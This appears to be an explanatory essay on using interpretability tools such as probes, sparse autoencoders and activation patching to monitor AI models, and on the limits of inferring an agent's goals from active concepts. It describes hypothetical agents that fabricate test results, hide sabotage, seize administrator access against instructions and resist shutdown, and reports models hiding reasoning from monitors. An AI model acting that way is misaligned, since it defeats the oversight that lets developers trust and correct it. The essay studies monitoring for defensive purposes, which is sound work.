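# Shared internal concepts in AI models and the limits of inferring goals from them

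## Concepts, circuits and goals: what a monitor sees and what it wants to know

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers can now find patterns in them that match concepts people can name, such as a bridge, a bug in some code, or the idea that something is fake. AI developers would like to use these patterns to detect misbehavior, but this is harder because models use the same pattern across many different tasks. If the pattern for "fake" appears while a model is working on a company's accounts, the model may be falsifying them, or it may have detected that someone else did.

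### Activations, concepts and circuits

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer computes an activation for the token, which is a vector, or list, of thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads a running vector called the residual stream and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the stream as a memory that all the layers share. At the first layer the stream holds little beyond the identity of the current token, and by the last it determines the model's prediction for the next one.

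One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept (many papers say "feature") is a direction in that space that corresponds to something nameable, and it is active when the activation reaches a long way in that direction. If h is the activation and d is a vector of length one pointing in the concept's direction, the dot product h · d measures how far. The usual working assumption is that an activation is roughly a sum of such pieces:

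h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is one concept's direction, and each a is the strength of that concept at that moment. Nearly all the strengths are zero. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a similar sum as a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis.

The linear representation hypothesis is useful but not exactly true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the claim that models represent every concept as a direction. Some models, for example, place the days of the week around a circle. The survey also describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers looked for a direction that separated black stones from white ones and got accuracies of only 62–75%. When they looked for "my stone" against "your stone" instead, accuracy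 reached 99%. The researchers' first labels did not match how the model represented the board, and the name given to any direction is likewise someone's interpretation of it.

Polysemantic neurons are easy to confuse with reused concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. This makes a model harder to read, but better tools reduce the problem. A reused concept has one meaning and serves several tasks. For example, a concept for "spider" might help both with counting legs and with writing a nursery rhyme. Better tools will not eliminate reuse, because it is not a defect.

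A circuit is the set of model components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spider and then from spider to eight. The components that perform these two steps, and the connections that carry "spider" from the first step to the second, form a circuit.

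### Tools that read activations and tools that change them

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "deceptive", from a model's activations. Researchers label some examples, collect the model's activations on them, and fit weights that separate those with the label from those without it. The probe can then score any new activation.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few concepts from a large dictionary. Training penalises it for rewriting inaccurately and for using too many concepts at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built dictionaries of up to about 34 million concepts for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 concepts were active on any one token. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers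 found concepts for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. So a model may be using a concept that is missing from the SAE's output. Another reading tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say.

Reading a concept from a model's activations shows only that the concept accompanies a behaviour. To find out whether the model uses the concept, researchers change its strength and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the concept's direction to the activation. When Templeton and colleagues raised a "Golden Gate Bridge" concept to ten times its normal maximum, the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Ablation removes the activation's component along the concept's direction.

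A swap replaces one concept with another at matching strength. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" while the model worked on the web-spinning question, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Activation patching is less precise. Researchers record an activation while the model processes one text, then paste it into the same place while it processes another. If the output shifts towards what the first text would have produced, the pasted activation carried something that mattered to the output. Researchers can trace a circuit by repeating this across layers and components.

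### Goals, intent and intermediate steps

None of these tools measures a goal directly, and people use the word loosely. Here, a goal is an outcome that a model's choices serve and that the model would still pursue by other means if the situation changed. Intent concerns a particular act, and an agent acts with intent when it does something because of the outcome it expects.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a test for intent. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money had been coming anyway. He knew the car would burn but did not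 intend it, since he would still have lit the fire if the car was going to be destroyed anyway.

An intermediate step is something an agent does on the way to a goal. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot whose job is to fetch coffee, and which therefore acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. By their test, the robot intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step that would happen anyway. But a robot restocking a kitchen would also acquire beans, so an observer who correctly identifies an intended step may still be wrong about the goal.

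A goal can also be described at different levels of detail. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse running through a maze towards some cheese. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internals. That seems too strong for monitoring purposes. A developer rarely needs the one true description of a goal, only a way to distinguish a few candidates that would lead to different actions later, such as cutting a corner to finish a job and sabotaging the job. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that evidence can settle a coarse question about a goal and leave a finer one open.

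### Why developers look inside

A monitor is any system that watches a model's text, actions or activations and raises an alarm. It is usually an advanced model that reviews another model's actions and chain of thought, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes while planning its actions. *Monitoring monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that even a weak monitor did better with access to this text.

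Written reasoning is only part of a model's computation, and what a developer most wants to know may be in the rest. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in monitoring written reasoning but conceded that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. Since then, models have become much better at working without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, with no written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes at most.

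AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed, the result shows that they can do this but doesn't measure how often they do it unprompted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

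Activations are appealing to monitor because the unwritten part of the model's computation passes through them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. This work informed probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, beneath reviews by other models. Google uses its probes to look for users who want help with cyberattacks, which is a property of the request, while OpenAI is looking for misalignment in its own agents, which is much closer to asking what the model is trying to do.

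### A coding agent and the concept "fake"

In an invented example, an online shop asks a coding agent, a model that can read and edit files and run programs, to repair the software that calculates refunds. Several automated tests are failing, and the shop wants them to pass by morning. Partway through, a monitor detects that the concept "fake" is strongly active in the agent's activations. This could mean at least four things.

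1. The input contains something fake. The tests run against a pretend bank, which programmers routinely set up so that no real money moves, and the agent is reading the file that defines it.
2. Another party is faking. Somebody has forged entries in the refund log, or the whole job is a staged exercise by people testing the agent, and the agent has noticed.
3. The agent is weighing a fabrication and may reject it. It could make the tests pass by writing in the expected answers by hand, and this option is under consideration alongside an honest repair.
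4. The agent is carrying out a fabrication. It is typing in the expected answers now.

More than one of these can be true at once. The agent may well be reading about the pretend bank when it decides to invent the results.

Although that case is invented, the same ambiguity appears in real models. Anthropic's researchers found "fake" active in Claude, the company's model, when it read search results planted to manipulate it and when it read a contrived scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail, which it did not commit. They also found "fake" active in a model that colleagues had trained to write sabotaged code. In that model, "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" were active too, at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests, but they were not active in an unmodified model. The surrounding concepts, or a comparison with a normal model, may therefore help a monitor tell these cases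 apart when one word is not enough. Two years earlier, Templeton and colleagues had found concepts for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, and cautioned that knowing about lies is different from being capable of lying, and that both are different from actually lying.

The central question is whether activations can distinguish these four situations and, if the agent is fabricating, whether they also reveal why. The agent might want a good rating from whoever reviews its work. It might be trying to meet the deadline and planning to confess in its summary. It might be hiding a fault it introduced on purpose. Or it may have misread the request and think the shop wants sample results for a demonstration. The edited file could be identical in all of these cases, and "fake" would accurately describe each.

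### Scoring an alarm

Researchers test such a detector on cases where they already know the answer, and they often report two numbers. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags. It depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a case. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen guilty case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

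Suppose a detector scores fourteen sessions of the coding agent. The agent fabricated results in four of them, and these score between 0.65 and 0.80. It fabricated nothing in the other ten. Nine of those score 0.60 or less, but one, in which the agent spent an hour investigating somebody else's forged log, scores 0.90. There are 4 × 10 = 40 ways to pair a session with fabrication and one without, and the detector scores the session with fabrication higher in 36 of them, so its AUROC is 36/40 = 0.90. With the threshold at 0.62, it flags all four fabrications and one of the other ten sessions, a false positive rate of 10%. If that rate is too high, the developer has to raise the threshold until the forged-log session is no longer flagged, and the detector then catches none of the fabrications even though its AUROC is still 0.90.

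This can happen with real detectors too. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. A suitable threshold can also become unsuitable when the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that routine updates to a model can shift a probe's false positive rate while its AUROC barely moves.

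False alarms become more likely over long tasks. Gao calculates that if a detector with a 5% false positive rate repeatedly checks an innocent agent, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten checks and about 64% after twenty. Checks within a single task are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure will usually be lower, but a coding agent may take hundreds of steps in a night.

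Both numbers also depend on which innocent cases the researchers include. If every innocent session in the test were a routine repair with nothing fake in it, a detector that responded only to the topic of fakery could score close to 1. It would still flag the agent that had uncovered the forged log.

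## Why an active concept can leave the goal open

Neuroscientists faced a problem like the coding agent's earlier, when they tried to infer what people were thinking or feeling from which brain regions were more active during a task. Their debate explains the first difficulty with reading goals from concepts, which is that a concept may also be active in plenty of innocent work. Two more difficulties remain even if a monitor identifies every concept correctly. Many goals call for the same steps, and the same behaviour can fit several combinations of goals, beliefs and ways of planning.

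### Reverse inference

Most brain-imaging experiments give people a task, such as reading, that should engage a particular mental process, and look for the regions that respond. Reverse inference starts from an active region and concludes that the process took place. The practice was so common that *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) called it an epidemic. In one of its examples, people played an exchange game and could punish players who cheated. Punishing a cheat activated the dorsal striatum, which other studies had connected with reward, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. Reward activates the striatum, but other things might too, so an active striatum doesn't prove that anybody felt rewarded.

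The inference can still be worth something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears when the hypothesis is true, divided by how often it appears when it is false. If the ratio is 1, seeing the signal doesn't change the odds.

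Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, indicates that a task involves language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.3, so seeing the region active would raise a 50% estimate that a task involves language to 69%. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. The ratio also depended on the size of the region examined, falling from 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide to 1.7 for one 40 mm wide, because the larger cube included tissue that responds to more kinds of task. A broad concept such as "fake" may be weaker evidence than a narrow one for the same reason.

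The same arithmetic applies to a monitor. Suppose a concept is active in 90% of the episodes in which a model deceives someone and in 5% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which is strong evidence by Poldrack's convention. But if one episode in 1,000 is deceptive, finding the concept active raises the odds of deception from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of about 1.8%. In 100,000 episodes, the concept would be active in 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and in 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent ones.

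Now suppose the model reuses the concept widely, so that it is active in 30% of innocent episodes and still active in 90% of deceptive ones. The likelihood ratio then falls from 18 to 3.

| Innocent episodes with the concept active | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deception if 1 episode in 1,000 is deceptive | Probability of deception if 20% are deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 18 | 1.8% | 82% |
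| 30% | 3 | 0.3% | 43% |

A rate of 20% might be realistic in a test designed to tempt the model, but a much lower rate might be realistic in ordinary use. The same alarm can therefore be convincing in the test and nearly always false in ordinary use, even if the model and the monitor haven't changed.

Even a probability of 1.8% can be useful, depending on what the developer does with the alarm. In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish weak reverse inference, which picks out hypotheses worth testing, from strong reverse inference, which gives grounds for accepting one. In the first row of the table, a reviewer who opened only flagged sessions would read fewer than 60 for each deceptive one, compared with 1,000 if they opened sessions at random. But a 1.8% probability would be a poor basis for announcing that the model is deceptive or for shutting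 it down automatically.

Calzavarini and Cevolani also recount a dispute that shows how much the conclusion depends on the alternatives considered. In 2015 the neuroscientists Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth, an automated database of brain-imaging papers, to argue that activity in one region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, is a selective sign of pain. Tal Yarkoni, who created the database, objected that they had largely compared pain with only three other groups of terms, and that they had compared the strength of the evidence for each association rather than the probability of each process given the activity. Interpretability researchers also risk considering too few alternatives whenever they name a concept. Even if "fake" fits better than three other labels, a fifth could fit better still.

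### Narrower tasks and wider patterns

One reply is to restrict the inference to a task the researcher already understands. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed calculating the likelihood ratio from earlier brain-imaging studies of the same task, rather than from studies of all tasks. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis but thought it a special case. Researchers nearly always use reverse inference in tasks where they don't know what to expect.

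A company monitoring its own coding agents is better placed than most neuroscientists to make this kind of inference. Its agents do the same kinds of job thousands of times, so it can measure how often "fake" is active during honest work on each kind. Suppose "fake" is active in 60% of honest sessions repairing tests that use a pretend bank, and in 1% of honest sessions translating product descriptions. If it is active in 90% of deceptive sessions on both jobs, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 for the repairs and 90 for the translations. If one session in 1,000 is deceptive, an alarm would then mean a 0.15% chance of deception for the repairs and about 8% for the translations. Poldrack's objection still applies to unfamiliar jobs, where a developer may most want a warning.

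Another reply is to read the whole pattern of activity. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) describes a classifier that identified, with more than 80% accuracy, which of eight tasks a person was doing. Guessing would score 12.5%, and the classifier was trained only on data from other people. A later classifier chose among 26 comparisons between task conditions and was right more than half the time, against about 4% for guessing. It tended to confuse similar tasks from different studies, which suggests that it had learned what the tasks required of people and not just the quirks of each experiment.

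Probes resemble these classifiers because they use a whole activation and can combine many concepts. Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that choosing correctly is much easier with only a handful of candidates, and probes share this limitation. A probe trained on honest and fabricated repairs has only had to distinguish between those two, and the session with the forged log may resemble neither.

Decoding also does not establish what the activity is for. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) distinguishes using brain activity as an indicator of a mental process from claiming that the activity carries out that process. In one study, researchers could decode reinforcement, roughly whether a person was being rewarded, from 30% of the small volumes into which a scanner divides the brain. These volumes lay in almost every major part of the brain, and it would be odd to conclude that they all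 process rewards. A monitor for deception in an AI model may need only an indicator, without an explanation, as long as the indicator keeps working. But if the indicator plays no part in producing the deception, a new model or a new kind of task could break the association without making the model any more honest.

Several concepts together can be far more informative than one. If five concepts each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and are independent, their combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243. If one episode in 1,000 is deceptive, seeing all five concepts active raises the probability of deception to about 20%, compared with 0.3% for a single concept. Independence here means that within both the innocent and the deceptive episodes, one concept being active doesn't make the others any more likely. Concepts such as "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" are unlikely to meet that condition, because they belong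 to the same subject.

Suppose a quarter of innocent episodes concern somebody else's fraud, and each of the five concepts is active in 90% of these and in 10% of the other innocent episodes. Each is then active in 30% of innocent episodes overall, as before. All five are active together in 59% of deceptive episodes (0.9⁵) and in about 15% of innocent ones, nearly all of them about somebody else's fraud, so the combined ratio is only 4. Adding more concepts of the same kind would not raise it, because they are active equally often whether the model is committing fraud or reading about it. The monitor would gain more from a concept that is active more often in one case than in the other, even if the difference is small.

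### Steps that serve many goals

Suppose a monitor has got past all this and knows exactly what the coding agent is doing, which is obtaining administrator access to the shop's server. One agent might want access in order to install a missing package and finish the repair. Another might want to delete the log entries that record a fault it introduced on purpose. If "administrator access" is active in both because both are taking the same step, then the goal affects the concept only through the step:

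goal → step → concept

In probabilities, this means P(concept | goal, step) = P(concept | step). For someone who already knows whether the agent is taking the step, the concept adds nothing about the goal. For someone who doesn't know, the concept is an imperfect sign of the step and can be no more informative about the goal than the step itself. This is an instance of a general result called the data processing inequality:

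I(goal; concept) ≤ I(goal; step)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

To put numbers on it, let a be the share of sessions in which an honest agent seeks administrator access, and b the share in which a saboteur does. Let the concept be active in a share p of sessions with the step and a share q of those without it. The likelihood ratio in favour of sabotage is then:

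[p × b + q × (1 − b)] / [p × a + q × (1 − a)]

If the two goals need the step equally often, a equals b, so the numerator and denominator are identical and the ratio is 1, however accurate the detector is. If saboteurs seek access in 40% of sessions and honest agents in 4%, observing the step directly gives a ratio of 10. A concept that is active in 95% of sessions with the step and 5% of those without it gives a ratio of 0.41/0.086, or about 4.8. The developer would therefore learn more about the goal from the server's record of who obtained access, if that record is complete. The concept might still reveal an attempt that the record missed.

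The argument depends on the step coming before the concept in the causal chain. If the concept becomes active while the agent is planning and leads to the step, the chain is goal → concept → step. The inequality then reverses, and the concept carries at least as much information about the goal as the step does. The goal may also affect the activations by a route that bypasses the step. When both agents ask for access, for example, the honest agent might have "install" active while the saboteur has "erase" active. So the theory rules out reading goals from concepts that merely accompany a shared step, but not from activations in general. A monitor has to look for concepts that still differ between goals when the step is the same.

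AI theorists have argued for other reasons about how many steps are shared in this way. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) proposed that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, is a robot built to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from playing, so it resists. More resources would help it play, so it breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals what it needs.

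The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Theorists usually use the thesis to predict what an agent will do when they know little about its goals, but it also explains why the agent's actions may reveal so little about those goals. For example, someone who caught the chess robot copying itself to another computer would have almost no reason to guess that its goal involved chess.

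But a step that is useful for two goals may be more common under one than the other, and the likelihood ratio depends on how common it is under each. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises Bostrom's statement of the thesis for inferring what agents will do from what would help them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Agents usually have several goals, and some rule out steps that would serve the others.

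This makes a drastic step more informative than simple convergence suggests, though it may reveal something other than the final goal. Nearly everyone wants money, so we can infer little from a bank robbery about what the robber plans to buy, but a good deal about the robber's scruples. Likewise, if a coding agent takes administrator access after being told not to, the developer learns that the agent gave the prohibition too little weight. The agent may have wanted to sabotage the shop or to finish on time. Its motive may matter less than its disregard for the instruction when the developer decides whether to let it keep working unsupervised.

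Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more modest version of the thesis mathematically. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and concludes, with qualifications, that the resulting agent would be more likely than not to pursue power. But in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, and then the thesis gives no prediction. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. When the options can't be ranked, an observer can learn about the agent's particular goals from its choice, because the choice must depend on them. Ordinary decisions, such as which of two files to edit first, may therefore distinguish goals that acquiring resources would not.

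### Goals, beliefs and ways of planning

Watching an agent for longer may help distinguish goals that share steps, since those goals may later require different actions, but there is a mathematical limit to what a developer can infer this way. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the actions to a reward that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000 and showed that it generally has many solutions. One is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good. To choose among the rest, they added preferences of their own, such as favouring rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

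They had at least assumed that the agent chooses well. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Almost any reward can fit the same behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Suppose the coding agent can either repair the refund software or write in the answers the tests expect, and it writes in the answers.

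| How the agent plans | Reward for writing in the answers | Reward for an honest repair | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Writes in the answers |
| Takes the worst option | 0 | 1 | Writes in the answers |
| Writes in the answers regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Writes in the answers |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably rule out absurd pairs like those in the second and third rows, because such pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. An observer also needs assumptions about how the agent plans, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

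This result is less of a problem for a monitor than for the machines that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann, which learn what people want in order to provide it. Such a machine would do terrible things if it settled on the second row. A developer watching an agent can treat two pairs as one if they produce the same action in every possible situation. The developer's problem is explanations that fit everything observed so far but predict different actions in a situation that hasn't happened yet. An agent that wants the tests to pass may behave for months like one that wants working refunds but takes passing tests as proof of them. The two will act differently when someone shows them a customer who received the wrong refund.

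Philosophers make the related point that an act reveals a desire only to someone who knows what the agent believes. A person who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect fierce sun and want shade. The coding agent that writes in the expected answers may believe the shop will rely on the results, or that the shop asked for sample output for a demonstration. A desire to mislead the shop fits only the first belief. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that calling a model strategically deceptive requires claims about both its beliefs and its goals, and that questions about these may have no determinate answer for current models. They refer readers to an earlier discussion by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann.

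Activations can help here because they give evidence about planning that behaviour, such as the edited file, doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument considers only which actions an agent takes in which situations, but a developer of a language model can also examine and change its activations. If the agent represents the likely result of each option, and changes its choice when researchers alter those representations, it isn't writing in the answers regardless of reward, so the third row is wrong. If it was honestly mistaken about the request, replacing "demonstration" with "live system" in its activations should make it stop.

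Activations might never distinguish the first row from the second, because "take the highest number" and "take the lowest" describe the same computation once every number changes sign. That ambiguity is harmless, since both predict the same actions. A more serious limit of this evidence is that the researcher has to identify the agent's belief correctly. Concluding from an active "demonstration" concept that the agent thinks it is preparing a demonstration is another reverse inference, because the agent may only be reading a file with that word in its name.

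### Represented, used, and used in a particular role

An intervention can show whether a concept matters to the output, but several explanations may still fit the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate three claims that researchers tend to conflate: that a network represents some information, that it uses the information to produce its behaviour, and that the information plays a particular role in the computation. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

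Representing information is the weakest of the three. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Language models can also encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. Similarly, the coding agent might represent "fake" without its choices depending on that representation.

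Ablations and swaps can show that a model uses the information, but the size of their effect can be misleading. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, whereas destroying the same region disrupts it only for a while. The sudden silencing upsets other circuits that depend on the region, so the effect exaggerates the region's own contribution to singing. In language models, the effect can instead understate a component's importance. When researchers disable some of a model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

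Establishing a concept's role takes an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation the component is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. Suppose that removing "fake" changes the file the coding agent edits, which might happen for any of three reasons. If the agent uses the concept to recognise the pretend bank, removing it should make the agent treat test payments as real money. If the concept serves as a warning that stops the agent from inventing results, removing it should make fabrication more common. If the concept is part of a plan to fabricate, removing it should make fabrication rarer and ideally leave honest repairs unchanged.

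That third result would be good evidence that the concept helps produce the fabrication. It would not show the agent's goal in fabricating, because an agent trying to please its reviewer and an agent hiding its own sabotage could both fabricate less without the concept.

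## How much machinery different tasks share

A monitor has trouble telling goals apart when a model uses the same internal parts for different purposes. To measure how often this happens, researchers identify the circuits for two or more tasks and compare them. Their estimates of the overlap range from almost nothing to well over half, partly because some tasks have more in common than others and partly because researchers measure overlap in different ways.

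### Two tasks in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small early model from OpenAI. In the indirect-object task, the model must identify who receives something. Given "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", it should continue with "Anna". In the coloured-objects task, a prompt might list a green cup, a red ball and a black pen, then ask what colour the ball is. The tasks differ in grammar and subject, but both require the model to pick one item from a short list and copy it.

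The researchers found the circuits using path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They took two prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether Tom or Anna gives the ball. While the model ran on one prompt, they replaced a single attention head's output with its output on the other, and let the change reach only one chosen later part of the model. If the model's preference for the right answer dropped, the head mattered to that later part. They started with the heads that act directly on the output, then looked for the heads that influence those, and continued back towards the input.

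In the indirect-object task, some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice. Their signal goes to inhibition heads, which steer the later mover heads away from the repeated name. The mover heads then copy the remaining name. In the coloured-objects task, many of the same heads detect that "ball" appears twice, but their signal goes to content-gatherer heads instead, which direct the mover heads towards the ball's colour.

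The indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits had 25 heads in common. Four heads appeared only in the first and three only in the second, so the circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads, so random sets of 29 and 28 would share about 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2 heads, or about 4% of the heads in the two sets combined. Chance overlap grows quickly with circuit size, and two random sets of 50 heads would share about 6.5.

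Circuits for other tasks are a better baseline than random sets, which are easy to beat because a few heads may help with almost any text. The model's circuit for naming a year later than a given year had 18 components, of which three also appeared in the indirect-object circuit and four in the coloured-objects circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components. Four of them, all mover heads, also appeared in both the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits.

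The study's most convincing evidence comes from correcting the model's errors. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the coloured-objects questions correctly, although it always named one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. The researchers forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: the three inhibition heads and another that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so the gain in accuracy alone proves little. But the mover heads, which they had not altered, also attended less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to the repeated name in the other task.

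The overlap was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, five of XL's indirect-object heads did the same job on both tasks. A larger model may have several heads that can do a job and use different ones for different tasks.

### Ways of measuring overlap

The 78% figure is an intersection over union, also known as the Jaccard index:

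overlap = components in both circuits / components in either circuit

The same 25 heads make up 86% of the indirect-object circuit and 89% of the coloured-objects circuit. The choice of measure matters more when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 10 heads lies inside one of 40, the index is only 0.25.

Researchers can also count edges, the connections between components. Two tasks may use the same heads but connect them differently, so edge overlap tends to be lower than component overlap. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found that in GPT-2 Small, component overlap was at least about 0.25 for every pair of tasks, while edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

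Another test is to run one task's circuit on the other task. Researchers leave the circuit's connections alone and feed every other connection activations from a prompt that has a different answer. The result is a score for cross-task faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the altered prompt) / (full model's score − score on the altered prompt)

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the altered prompt.

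Overlap and faithfulness usually rise together, but moderate overlap can be a poor predictor of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country a capital belongs to with one for naming the category a word belongs to, such as gems for diamonds. The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit's faithfulness was 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit's was only 0.2 on the category task. An overlap score can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. It also counts every component equally, although removing one might make the model fail completely and removing another might barely affect it.

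Running a circuit by itself can also mislead. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) re-examined the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small using prompts altered so that both names appeared at least twice. A procedure that discards repeated names should fail on these prompts, yet the model still usually chose the right name. The new circuits identified for the two kinds of altered prompt reused every component of the original, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%.

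However, the original circuit, run alone, did better on these prompts than the full model. The test had cut the routes through which the heads that detect repetition would have responded to the correct name, so they could respond only to the wrong one. The circuit therefore got the answer right for a reason that doesn't apply in the full model. A high faithfulness score could come from the same kind of accident.

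### More tasks and larger models

Later studies compared many more tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Half the tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half tested reasoning or knowledge. The median edge overlap between two tasks was only 0.11. The circuits for the indirect-object task, the coloured-objects task and a task about which item is in which box overlapped more, at 0.27 on average, which fits the earlier result from GPT-2.

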